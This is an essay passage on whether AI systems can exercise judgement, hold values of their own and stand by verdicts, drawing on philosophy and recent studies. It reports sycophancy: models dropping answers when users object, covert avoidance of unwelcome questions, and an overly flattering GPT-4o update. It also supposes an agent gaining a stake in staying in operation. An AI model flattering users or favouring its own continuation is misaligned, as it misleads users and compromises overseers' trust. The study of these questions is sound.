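To judge in this sense, a system must direct its thinking at the world and not just at the data it holds. It must distinguish things from its representations of them, and what is actual from what is only possible or is impossible. Things must matter to it, so that it has something at stake, and it must care about these distinctions against a background of other commitments. A nurse whose screen lists a patient as dead while the patient is talking to her rejects the record at once, because it is only a record of the patient. A reckoning system, as Cantwell Smith describes it, has no such commitment to the patient over the record. Someone who judges the *Origin* similarly checks a summary against the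 book, and the book against the evidence from pigeons and fossils.

These stakes are broader than a possible loss of money or reputation, because the judge has to care whether she has got the world right. Cantwell Smith also wanted her thought to be dispassionate, so she need not care which answer wins. He did not claim that only human beings could judge, but he saw no current approach to AI that would lead to judgement. He feared that people would give machines tasks that require judgement, and that reckoning would impress people so much that they would stop expecting anything more from one another.

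Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a similar case against language models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and compare each with a stage of a language model's processing. They find a "fault" at every stage, and three of these concern stakes or experience. First, they argue, a model has statistical associations among words in place of memories of particular events in its life. Second, emotions and goals direct people's thinking, but training on raters' preferences only shifts a model's tendencies. Third, people can lose relationships and livelihoods through their mistakes, while a model's errors "carry no internal repercussions". They coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and hold that it persists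 even when the answers are accurate.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors draw some of these contrasts too sharply. They write that people can withhold judgement whereas a model must always produce an answer, but a model can answer "I can't tell which essay is better", and an examiner who suspends judgement also has to write something. They also deny that a model has any internal signal of its own uncertainty, but *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, had reported that large models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct. The claim about repercussions is stronger, but it doesn't by itself show that repercussions improve judgement, which lawyers have long had reason to doubt.

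### Judges with nothing at stake

Courts expect a judge with a financial interest in a case to withdraw, which lawyers call recusal. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside decrees that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the United States Supreme Court reversed a conviction by a village mayor who was paid for trying liquor cases only if he convicted the defendant.

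Recusal replaces a judge who has a stake in which side wins. The new judge still has a reputation to lose, and a higher court may reverse her. So the practice supports Cantwell Smith's combination of caring about getting the decision right and not caring who wins, rather than the idea that judges do best with no stakes at all.

Some people have wanted to remove even more of the person from judgement. Weizenbaum quotes the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1892 that a scientist should strive above all for "self-elimination in his judgments". Weizenbaum thought this advice urged people to turn themselves into instruments. The philosophers who praised the disinterested judge mostly wanted something less drastic.

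David Hume, in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), said that a true judge of art needs good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice, a wide range of comparisons and freedom from prejudice. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume's critic must set aside friendship or enmity towards the author, but he still has to experience the work himself. Hume also accepted that a critic's own life would shape his taste. He thought it natural for a man to prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and saw no need to correct either preference.

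Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that pleasure in the beautiful is disinterested, because it does not depend on wanting the thing to exist. Someone who condemns a palace as a vain waste of poor people's labour may be right, but has not said whether it is beautiful. Kant's judge still has to feel the pleasure. He held that beauty exists only for beings who are both animal and rational, whereas what is good holds for every rational being. On his account, a system that feels nothing cannot judge the palace beautiful, even though it is indifferent to whether the palace exists.

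Adam Smith's impartial spectator, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), is an imagined onlooker with no special connection to the people involved. Smith thought we need him because we are partial to ourselves. A man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, he wrote, but would snore through the ruin of a hundred million strangers in China. The spectator has nothing at stake, but he does have sympathy, which for Smith means imagining oneself in another person's situation and feeling something of what that person feels. A spectator who had never felt pain or fear would have little basis for imagining what others feel.

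Roderick Firth came closest to describing an impersonal judge in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). He proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine everything vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. It still has to react to what it contemplates, because Firth explained rightness by that reaction.

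Like all these judges, a language model has no personal stake in the result. It is much less clear whether it has anything like their delicacy, pleasure, sympathy or approval. DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* discusses a proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg to use AI in choosing who receives a donated kidney. They would survey people about which features of patients should count, then remove the influence of features such as race. A system trained on the corrected judgements could act as something like an ideal observer. The approval in this scheme comes from the people surveyed, and the system makes it more consistent.

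In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) hypothesizes that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere". The philosopher John Rawls had asked people to choose principles for their society as if they did not know their own class, race or talents. People can't forget who they are, but a language model has no childhood or inherited wealth to forget, loses nothing when taxes rise, and has learned from the writings of people in very many positions. Its even-handed tone could come from impartial reasoning, but it could equally come from averaging the opinions in its training text, from the outlook of the educated English speakers who wrote much of that text, or from later training that rewards inclusive language. To tell these apart, Neuman proposes describing invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, only by income, health and opportunity. If the model's decisions change when familiar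 labels replace the invented names, it is responding to the labels.

Neuman's caution is right, because a judge with no interest in a case can still be prejudiced. A model has nothing to gain if Darwin gets the credit for natural selection instead of Wallace. But people have written far more about Darwin, and a model could favour him for that reason alone. Hume listed freedom from prejudice as a separate achievement that a critic had to work for.

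Neuman adds that the lack of stakes may not last. An AI agent with a long memory and a standing objective could find that staying in operation helps it meet the objective. If someone then asked the agent whether the office should replace it, it would have an interest in the answer, much as Lord Cottenham did. Courts try to remove that kind of stake, and having it would not make the agent care whether its advice was right.

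People who disagree about whether a judge needs stakes often have different stakes in mind. Stakes might give the judge a reason to get the verdict right, supply evidence from experience, settle which differences matter, or ensure that someone bears the consequences. A model without stakes is at a disadvantage only where nothing else can serve the same purpose.

### A reason to get it right

A critic who expects readers to remember her mistakes has a reason to take care. Nothing is at stake for a thermometer, but we trust it because somebody checked it against known temperatures. Developers can do the same with a language model where outcomes are available, by scoring its answers and adjusting it until it does better. Reputation and scoring both work only if mistakes come to light. Where nobody ever finds out who was right, a critic with a reputation to protect has a reason to sound right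 whether or not she is, and people complain of the same fault in models.

A historian can mark answers to part of the Darwin question right or wrong, because letters and reviews from the 1860s show which arguments naturalists found persuasive. But no outcome shows whether persuasiveness is the right standard. The relevant outcomes for a new monograph may take decades to appear, and a memoir of grief may never have usable ones, since sales and prizes are poor measures of whether a book is truthful about loss.

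A historian may check a quotation that nobody else will ever check because she wants it to be right, which is what Cantwell Smith was asking for. A system can imitate much of this by following a fixed procedure of checking every quotation. It is less clear what could replace her when the procedure itself is at fault. Suppose a university scores assessments of its scholars' books by how well they predict citations, and this leads assessors to undervalue books in small fields. A historian who cares about the books has a reason to object to the scoring. The scores give a system no such reason, though it may raise the problem if a user asks or if its training happens to have made it likely to.

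### Evidence from experience

DeVita argues that people gain moral knowledge from experience that no training data can replace. He imagines an emergency department after a pile-up, with more injured people than the staff can treat. The physicians keep moving between medical facts and questions about what they owe each patient, revising their judgements as the scene changes. He thinks they can do this because they have learned about other people through years of living among them, and he contends that the mixture of facts and morals is too complex to compute.

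He asserts this last claim more than he proves it. But medical training offers some support for the rest of the argument, since hospitals do not let students who have only read about emergencies run an emergency department. Physicians learn something on the ward that is missing from their textbooks, or at least hard to get from them.

Instead of experience, a model has testimony, the written reports of people who were there. Everyone relies on testimony to some extent. Adam Smith began *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* by observing that we have no immediate experience of what other people feel. On the Darwin question, the model is hardly worse off than a historian today, since neither existed in 1859. Both rely on letters and memoirs even for the effect of the *Origin* on how people saw themselves, which depends on what it felt like to lose a religious certainty.

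Grief is different, because many readers have been through it. Suppose two widows have written memoirs that nobody has reviewed. In one, the author weeps at the funeral and slowly learns to live again. In the other, the author keeps paying her husband's phone bill for three years so that she can ring and hear his greeting. Many bereaved readers would say the second is closer to the truth. Part of what they know is that grief often shows in small acts that make no practical sense, and a model can learn this from other people's books. Joan Didion wrote in *The Year of Magical Thinking* (2005) that she could not give away her dead husband's shoes, because he would need them if he came back. A model that has learned from hundreds of such accounts may even correct for a fault in experienced readers, who can judge other people's grief by their own. For example, a widower who felt only sorrow may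 not believe a woman who writes that she also felt relief.

Testimony has gaps because people leave out what they are ashamed of and what seems too obvious to mention. Prosperous and literate people also produce far more of the written record than anyone else, as Neuman points out. Readers with experience can sometimes notice what is missing. A model could ask them, but it would again be relying on their experience.

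The bereaved reader also recognises something in the phone bill, and testimony does not seem able to replace that recognition. Kant thought that a hundred people praising a poem cannot make it beautiful to someone who does not find it so, and that nobody can reach a judgement of taste by counting opinions. A model may predict, perhaps very accurately, that widows will recognise themselves in the book. An editor can use that prediction to decide whether to publish, but an author who asks whether the book rings true may want to hear from someone who recognised their own experience in it.

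### Which differences matter

Harry Frankfurt argued in his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005) that nobody can find out what is important without already caring about something. His earlier essay *The importance of what we care about* (1982) starts from the fact that we are "creatures to whom things matter".

Frankfurt concluded that nothing is important to a person unless it makes a difference that the person cares about. An important thing must make a difference, and since some differences are trivial, that difference must itself be important. But then the same question arises about the difference, and so on without end. He argued that only caring can stop this regress.

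For Frankfurt, caring about something is more than wanting it. You may want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the desire disappears. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and feels it as a lapse if the desire fades. Caring also gives her a stake in the thing and makes her vulnerable, because she loses something when it is harmed.

He held that a person makes an attitude her own by identifying with it now, whatever caused her to have it. His account therefore does not disqualify a machine's attitudes merely because they came from training. But good performance would not be enough for him. He noted that an insect dodging a swatter adjusts its movements intelligently without deliberating about anything.

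One of Frankfurt's examples shows how a judge might manage without caring. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health and vitamins are necessary for it. A chemist can work this out without caring about the Greeks. In the same way, a user can supply the concern and a model can work out what follows from it. If a teacher says she wants fifteen-year-olds to understand why living things seem designed, the model has enough information to choose natural selection as the idea to teach. If she wants them to understand why a bat's wing has the same bones as a human hand, it should choose common descent.

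The difficulty comes when the user has no standard to give and hopes the answer will teach her what to care about. Frankfurt thought that a person who suspended all her convictions could not begin to work this out. A model can still answer her by relying on what most writers on Darwin have cared about. That answer may help her, since people do learn what to care about from others, but she would be wrong to think it shows what is important independently of anyone's concerns.

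Caring can also lead people astray. *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) challenges Frankfurt's principle that whatever a person cares about is thereby important to him, arguing that caring may blind him to what really is important to him and strengthen a false belief. For example, a widow who cares above all about defending her husband's reputation might cut a page about the phone bill from her memoir because it makes him look adored for no reason. An editor who never met him might see that it was the best page. Frankfurt could answer that the page is important only because she also cares about being truthful. Even then, the editor, who doesn't share her attachment, is the one who notices the mistake, and a model might notice it too.

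Written standards are also a poor substitute for caring because they can leave out what matters. Rousse (2025), in a seminar talk based on work with David Spivak, argues that what we call values are abstractions from caring, and that people forget this and treat them as fixed data, for example in the preference boxes on a dating app. He suggests that caring itself is an attunement to what is significant, and that it resists complete formalisation. A memoir of grief might meet a written standard of honesty, exact detail and no self-pity, and still be lifeless. A user can give the model examples, reject its first ranking and explain why, which probably does a good deal to narrow the gap between the standard and what the user cares about. But at each step somebody who cares about the books has to notice that the ranking is wrong.

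### Someone to bear the consequences

When a critic signs a review, readers take her signature as a sign that she means it, and they can stop trusting her if she turns out to be careless. Weizenbaum worried that computers would remove this safeguard because no human being would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", a remark Berry returns to in *The Limits of Computation*.

Other people can bear the consequences of a model's bad verdicts. A publisher that rejects books on a model's advice loses money if the advice is bad, so it has a reason to check the advice. The model's developer may lose customers. The developer can also retrain or withdraw the model, which may correct it but does not punish it unless there is something it minds losing. Who should be held responsible for a verdict is a separate question from whether the verdict was well judged.

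A mistake about Darwin usually does little harm, though pupils would lose out if an education board relied on it and dropped common descent from the syllabus. A mistake about the memoir may do the widow a great deal of harm. If she abandons the manuscript because she was told the phone bill is sentimental, whoever told her is responsible for that loss. A friend who said it would have to see her again, and would probably have read the chapter twice first. A model instructed to take equal care might well do so. Some writers would still want the opinion of someone who had risked the friendship to give it, and I do not see how a publisher's or developer's losses could replace that risk.

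### Comparing errors

People often fall short of Cantwell Smith's standard. A tired reader with a grudge against an author is fully capable of judgement, but may still do worse than a program that lacks that capacity. Someone with seventy manuscripts to sort needs to know how often each makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. If the program's mistakes are fewer and less serious, the fact that it doesn't care about the manuscripts seems a poor reason to prefer the reader.

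Cantwell Smith also assumes that good thinking requires a judge to be engaged with the world. A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, would see no need for this. On the utilitarian view, a system needs accurate data about welfare and the ability to work out the best result, and engagement with the world may only bias it. The history of calculation gives another reason for suspicion, because "judgement" may be only the latest name for whatever machines cannot yet do. In the eighteenth century, people admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the foundation of all thought, including judgement. Once machines could calculate, people came to regard calculation as mindless work.

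Cantwell Smith could answer that falling short of a standard is different from having no relation to it. The tired reader knows he ought to have read the last chapter, and reminding him of this may get him to read it. Cantwell Smith's book makes a similar point about public debate. He thinks it often fails to meet the norms of judgement, but that people's complaints about it show they have not forgotten those norms. This is a fair reply about what judgement is, but it doesn't help an author whose manuscript the tired reader has already rejected.

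He would have a better answer if he questioned the comparison itself. As Prewitt points out about tests of value judgements, whoever counts the errors has to use somebody's verdict as the answer key. Suppose someone in 1900 had scored answers to the Darwin question against the opinion of leading biologists. Many of them doubted natural selection, so an answer that put it first might well have lost marks. A high score would have shown that a system agreed with those biologists, but not whether they were right. Comparing error rates therefore cannot replace judgement altogether, though this does not make human judges reliable. Thomas Bell had every human capacity when he looked back on 1858 and saw no revolutionary discovery.

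The two positions also lead to different rules for use. If a system cannot judge, Cantwell Smith would have us use it only when we are prepared to take responsibility for every step it takes and all the data it relies on. That is far too strict for a scholar choosing which of forty papers to open first, since she will find out within minutes if the paper is no good. It is more reasonable for the emergency department, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. The harm a mistake would do and the chance of noticing it in time seem a better guide than his division between reckoning and judgement, which does not by itself determine which tasks belong on which side.

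## Whether current AI systems have values of their own and stand by a verdict

Suppose a model reads the salt-tax monograph and picks out its tables of household salt purchases as the most important contribution, because they are new evidence. It may favour new evidence whenever it judges a history book. Or the wording of the question may have led it to the tables, and another wording would have led it to the thesis about royal finance. One answer can't show which explanation is right, so to tell a value from a habit of producing certain words, we have to see how the model answers and acts in many cases.

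If the model values new evidence, it should still choose the tables when the user rewords the question or lists the candidates in another order. It should also act on the preference, for example by giving the tables more room when it summarises the book. The preference should fit with its other preferences. A model that ranks evidence above originality, originality above style and style above evidence has no consistent view of what matters in a book. The model should also keep the preference when the user disapproves. Passing one of these tests proves little, since a model that answered "natural selection" to every question about Darwin would pass the rewording test. People don't pass all of them reliably either, so the results are a matter of degree.

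*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences, and experiments can test whether a model has values in this modest sense. Even a model that passed every such test might feel nothing and have no motive behind its verdicts.

### Coherent choices and the form of the question

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claimed that language models already have value systems, and that these become more coherent as models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of events by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each event.

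To explain the choices, they gave every event x a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. The utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the difference into a probability. If one set of averages and variances predicts a model's choices well, the model is choosing much as if it had a ranking in mind. The predictions improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

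Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. When they removed the middle option, it again ranked lives in some countries above others. They averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates between lives, so the comparison with the original study is loose. They also gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between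 countries.

The "no preference" result weakens Mazeika and his co-authors' case less than it first appears to. If GPT-4o had no leaning, its forced answers should have split roughly evenly once the researchers balanced the order of the options. An interviewer who has to choose between two equally good candidates may keep choosing the one from her home town, though she would call it a tie if she could. She has a leaning, but we'd hesitate to call it one of her values, because she doesn't follow it when she is allowed to call a tie. GPT-4o may be similar, or it may answer "no preference" because raters liked that answer.

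Forced choices seem to hold up better than survey answers when only the form of the question changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherence researchers find with this method persists through translation into seven languages and changes to the phrasing and option labels. However, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options and found that the order of the options mattered more at some time horizons than at others. For Anthropic's Claude models, it mattered most at 20 to 50 years.

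An absence of cycles is also weaker evidence of values than it seems. A program that always picked the longer description would produce no cycles, yet it would value at most length. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether a model's preferences carry over to altered cases. If a model prefers the salt-tax monograph to a rival because of its evidence, it should still prefer the monograph after the author adds more evidence.

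They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, ordered by how much they had of whatever made the statement attractive. They checked the ladders and kept 100. They then had 16 configurations of recent models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a ladder and comparison statement if it chose each stronger version at least as often as the weaker ones.

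The models passed 59.5% of the time on average. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning switched on (a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering). But when asked to compare two versions of the same statement directly, the models picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time. So they could tell which version was stronger, but often failed to apply this when comparing a version with something else.

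Larger models did not always do better in the GPT-5.4 family. With reasoning off, the standard model passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller Mini passed 54.1%. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, raising the smallest one's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%, but one version of GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning on.

This pass mark is harsh, since a model fails if it chooses one version ten times in 20 and the next version nine times. But a model that ignored the differences between versions would pass, because its rate of choosing them would never fall. Opus 4.6 didn't respond much to the differences, which may explain part of its high score. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place on the ladder helped predict choices they had held back from the analysis. So the models' preferences mostly run in the right direction but are unreliable in detail. If a model ranks forty papers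 on salt taxes, the difference between eleventh and twelfth place probably doesn't mean much.

The failure rate also varied by topic. With reasoning turned on, models passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about freedom, and that the models reproduce it.

### Whether preferences guide action

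All these experiments depend on what a model says it would choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. In one experiment, the models could either do a task a set number of times or do it twice as many times. They chose the smaller number more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, even when both involved the same amount of text. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Developers had no obvious reason to train it in, since customers pay for tedious work.

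In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They favoured questions that asked them to explain concepts. All 20 tended to avoid requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements, which are among the requests most likely to call for an appraisal.

Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models, as *Utility Engineering* had. This need not contradict the ladder results, because a model can rank a fixed set of questions consistently and still go wrong when someone alters them. For professional tasks, the link between capability and coherence became weak and statistically insignificant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position. Liking a task also differs from valuing its subject. A model may prefer explaining natural selection to recommending a biology textbook without judging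 natural selection to be important.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that models endorse on a questionnaire with their decisions in 3,000 real-world dilemmas. The two matched only weakly, but the same was true of the 47 people who took part, so the mismatch can't show that models lack values unless it shows the same about people. However, the decisions of any two of the ten models correlated at 0.99 or above, while people's decisions varied widely.

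This uniformity matters if many people take advice from the same few systems. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, and had three models pick an option. The models consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others. About 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the options, so the preference passes a basic test of stability. One weakness is that GPT-4o, one of the three models, also identified the value behind each option, although two of the researchers checked 800 of its labels and accepted 92%.

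### Following the wrong feature

A preference can be stable and still be based on the wrong thing. A reader might praise five history books for their new evidence, and all five might happen to be short. If a model then kept recommending short books to her, its recommendations would be consistent, but they would be based on length instead of the new evidence she valued.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this ambiguity. They showed a model examples of a user's choices in which a value always appeared with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always choose an option that avoided harm and was worded formally over one that was just and worded informally. They then swapped the features, so that the option that avoided harm was informal and the just one formal, and asked the model which the user would choose. They counted how often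 the model followed the value rather than the superficial feature.

Across nine models, the rate was 0.30, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The models were mostly following the style. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Giving them more examples made almost no difference.

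The experiment tests whether a model can work out someone else's values, so it doesn't directly show whether the model has values of its own. It is also deliberately artificial, because values and styles rarely coincide perfectly in real life. The researchers accept that predicting the choice from style is sometimes reasonable. In a related check, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, and models also did well with that information. How people would do on the original test is unknown. The nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

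Still, developers face the same ambiguity when they train a model on raters' choices. If raters prefer answers that are both well reasoned and confidently phrased, developers can't tell from the choices which quality the model should learn.

A different confusion arises when one kind of value affects judgements of another. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences about 17 actions, from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings for morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and the grammar of a sentence about spending one's savings on clean water for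 villages at 9.29.

The models' moral ratings stayed close to people's, so the error was mainly in their grammar ratings. The closed commercial models did not confuse morality with grammar, but some of them failed a similar test with prices. The researchers mentioned a watch or a clock in a sentence about a good or bad deed and asked the models to rate the object's economic value. In GPT-5.4 nano, the moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.46. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with morality in open models, the confusion went away, which suggests that the pattern had caused it.

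A model of this kind might call a memoir well written because its author was brave, or think less of a scientific idea because people later put it to cruel uses. Human reviewers do this too. But someone who asks for a characterising judgement by one standard needs the model to keep other standards out of it. A user could easily miss the influence of those other standards, because the model's stated reasons would be about prose or evidence.

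### Objections without reasons

A model could have coherent preferences, act on them, and still drop its verdict as soon as a user seemed displeased. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer toward what the user seems to want. Sycophancy bears on whether a model has a will of its own, so coherent preferences alone don't settle that question.

An objection that contains no argument best tests whether a model stands by its verdict, because it gives the model no new information except that someone is unhappy. In *Are You Sure?*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten models classify texts and then challenged them with questions like the one in the title. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell.

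In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) disputed three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were corrections. The model went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of all cases, and from right to wrong in about 15%. An objection can be a good reason to check one's work, so a model that never changed its answer would be a poor judge.

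Most value judgements can't be checked against an answer key, so it is harder to tell whether a model has given in or reconsidered. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *ELEPHANT* by giving 11 models the same moral conflicts from each side's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Because both accounts described the same conflict, no new argument could justify both answers, and the model had no consistent verdict to stand by.

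Sycophancy also varies between models. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) repeatedly pressed 17 models and counted how many turns each held its position. Training a model to give answers that people prefer tended to make it yield sooner, while larger models and those trained to reason held out longer. All the models in these four studies are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

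Some evidence covers newer models, but it concerns avoidance. In the experiment where models chose which question to answer, Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. On average, a model would choose an otherwise similar question from the comparison group over one of these about six times out of seven. They call this covert sycophancy, and suggest that training has taught models not to flatter people openly but hasn't removed the underlying tendency. A user who asks whether her novel is any good doesn't usually offer the model another question, but the model may still be able to avoid hers by talking about the plot.

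In one reported conversation, a 2026 model openly gave up its verdict when challenged. A writer in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, sent their essay on taste to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which found five flaws. When the writer disputed them, the model withdrew all five and wrote that it had been too quick to judge. This is a single anecdote from someone with a thesis to defend. The writer also says they countered the criticisms with "arguments and vibes", so the model may have had good reason to withdraw some of them.

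The essay argues that taste consists mainly in rejecting things, and that companies cannot afford to sell a product that rejects what its customers love. Virginia Woolf despised *Ulysses* and Nabokov thought it a masterpiece, and neither would have changed position to please a friend. But firmness alone isn't taste, because bigots are firm too. We want a critic who will change a verdict in response to a good argument, but not because someone is upset by it. The essay also concedes that nothing intrinsic prevents an AI system from having taste, and blames commercial incentives. If that is right, a developer willing to annoy some customers could change the behaviour.

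### What developers say they intend

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude describing the character it hopes to produce. In it, the company rejects training a model to care only about conforming to outside instructions, partly because it worries that such a model would have no other ethical grounding if it ever stopped conforming. Anthropic instead tries to give Claude values of its own, while asking it to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. It also wants Claude to give honest assessments that people may not want to hear.

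OpenAI is more wary of a model with goals of its own. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to pursue no goals beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself. The two companies largely agree on sycophancy. OpenAI does not want a model to change its position solely to agree with the user, and it wants the model to offer constructive criticism rather than praise when someone asks for feedback.

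These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but their models don't always comply. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way, and that this had probably weakened other signals that held sycophancy in check. Publishing the documents also makes what a model says about its own values less useful as evidence. If a developer trains a model on a description of a character with firm values, the model will probably describe itself as having firm values, whether or not it keeps them under pressure.

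### Whether trained values belong to the system

Any values a model has could be its own even if they came from its developer or the people who wrote its training text. A woman's honesty is her own even if she learned it from her mother, and on Frankfurt's account, too, the origin of an attitude doesn't decide whose it is.

Heylighen offers a better reason to treat models differently. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and he traces their values to that need. An animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors that swallowed poison left fewer offspring. A language model produces text for other people, and in his view its goals come from their requests. It absorbs human values from its training text, but those values don't serve any drive of its own. This account explains how values began better than it explains what makes them someone's own. A person may value justice enough to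 die for it, and we don't think that value is any less hers because it does nothing for her survival. Heylighen's account also has trouble with the aversion to tedium, which seems to come neither from users' requests nor from anything developers wanted.

A model's judgement can rest on preferences its developer intended, even if its unintended preferences might seem more truly its own. Suppose a model dislikes alphabetising, which no one intended, and praises careful evidence because Anthropic hoped it would. The preference for careful evidence is the one that could support a verdict on a book.

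Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, asks what would make an attitude belong to a system rather than merely occur in it. She requires something like a body whose regulation gives the system stakes, continuity over time so that experiences build up into a history, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. She also thinks good outputs are not enough to show good values, and that we need evidence that the dispositions survive disturbance and changes in incentives. The first requirement will persuade only people who already think that a judge needs stakes. The continuity requirement is harder to dismiss, because people carry their inherited values through a continuous history of experience, which most models cannot do.

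A biologist may grow up believing that natural selection was Darwin's great contribution because her teachers said so. Later she reads about the doubts biologists had about natural selection around 1900, argues with a colleague who thinks the great contribution was common descent, and either changes her mind or keeps her view for better reasons. After that the view is hers in a way it wasn't at school. A model can go through the same arguments in a single conversation, and may handle them well. But unless a memory feature or further training preserves the result, it will have no effect on the model's conversation with the next user.

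## How well AI systems pick out what matters in a text

A model's preferences may lead it to the parts of a book that a good reader would choose, whether or not those preferences are its own. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the model judges anything, by comparing what it picks out of a text with what people pick out. They usually use summaries, because anyone who shortens a text has to decide what to leave out. They call the importance of a piece of information within a text its salience, and treat its inclusion in a short summary as a sign of salience. Ranking one work against another is a separate task that needs other evidence.

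### Measuring agreement

Suppose a historian ranks five ideas in the salt-tax monograph from 1 to 5, and a model gives the same ideas the ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the two orders match. For n ideas without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an idea's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Here four ideas differ by one place and one doesn't differ at all, so the sum is 4 and ρ = 1 − 6·4/(5·24) = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and random orders give 0 on average.

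With only five ideas, a correlation of 0.8 could be luck. Eight of the 120 possible orders score 0.8 or more against the historian's, so a random order would do so about once in 15 tries. The correlation also doesn't show that the model and the historian disagreed about first place. The model put her second idea at the top. If it had chosen the same top idea as she did and reversed the other four, ρ would have been 0, but that answer would have been more useful to someone who only wanted to know the most important idea.

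A model's correlation with people also means little unless we know how closely qualified people agree with one another on the same judgement, which is called the human agreement baseline. If two historians' rankings of the five ideas correlate at 0.3, a model that correlates at 0.3 with each of them is as close to either as they are to each other. If the historians correlate at 0.95, a model that correlates at 0.8 with each is probably missing something both of them noticed.

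### What models keep when space is short

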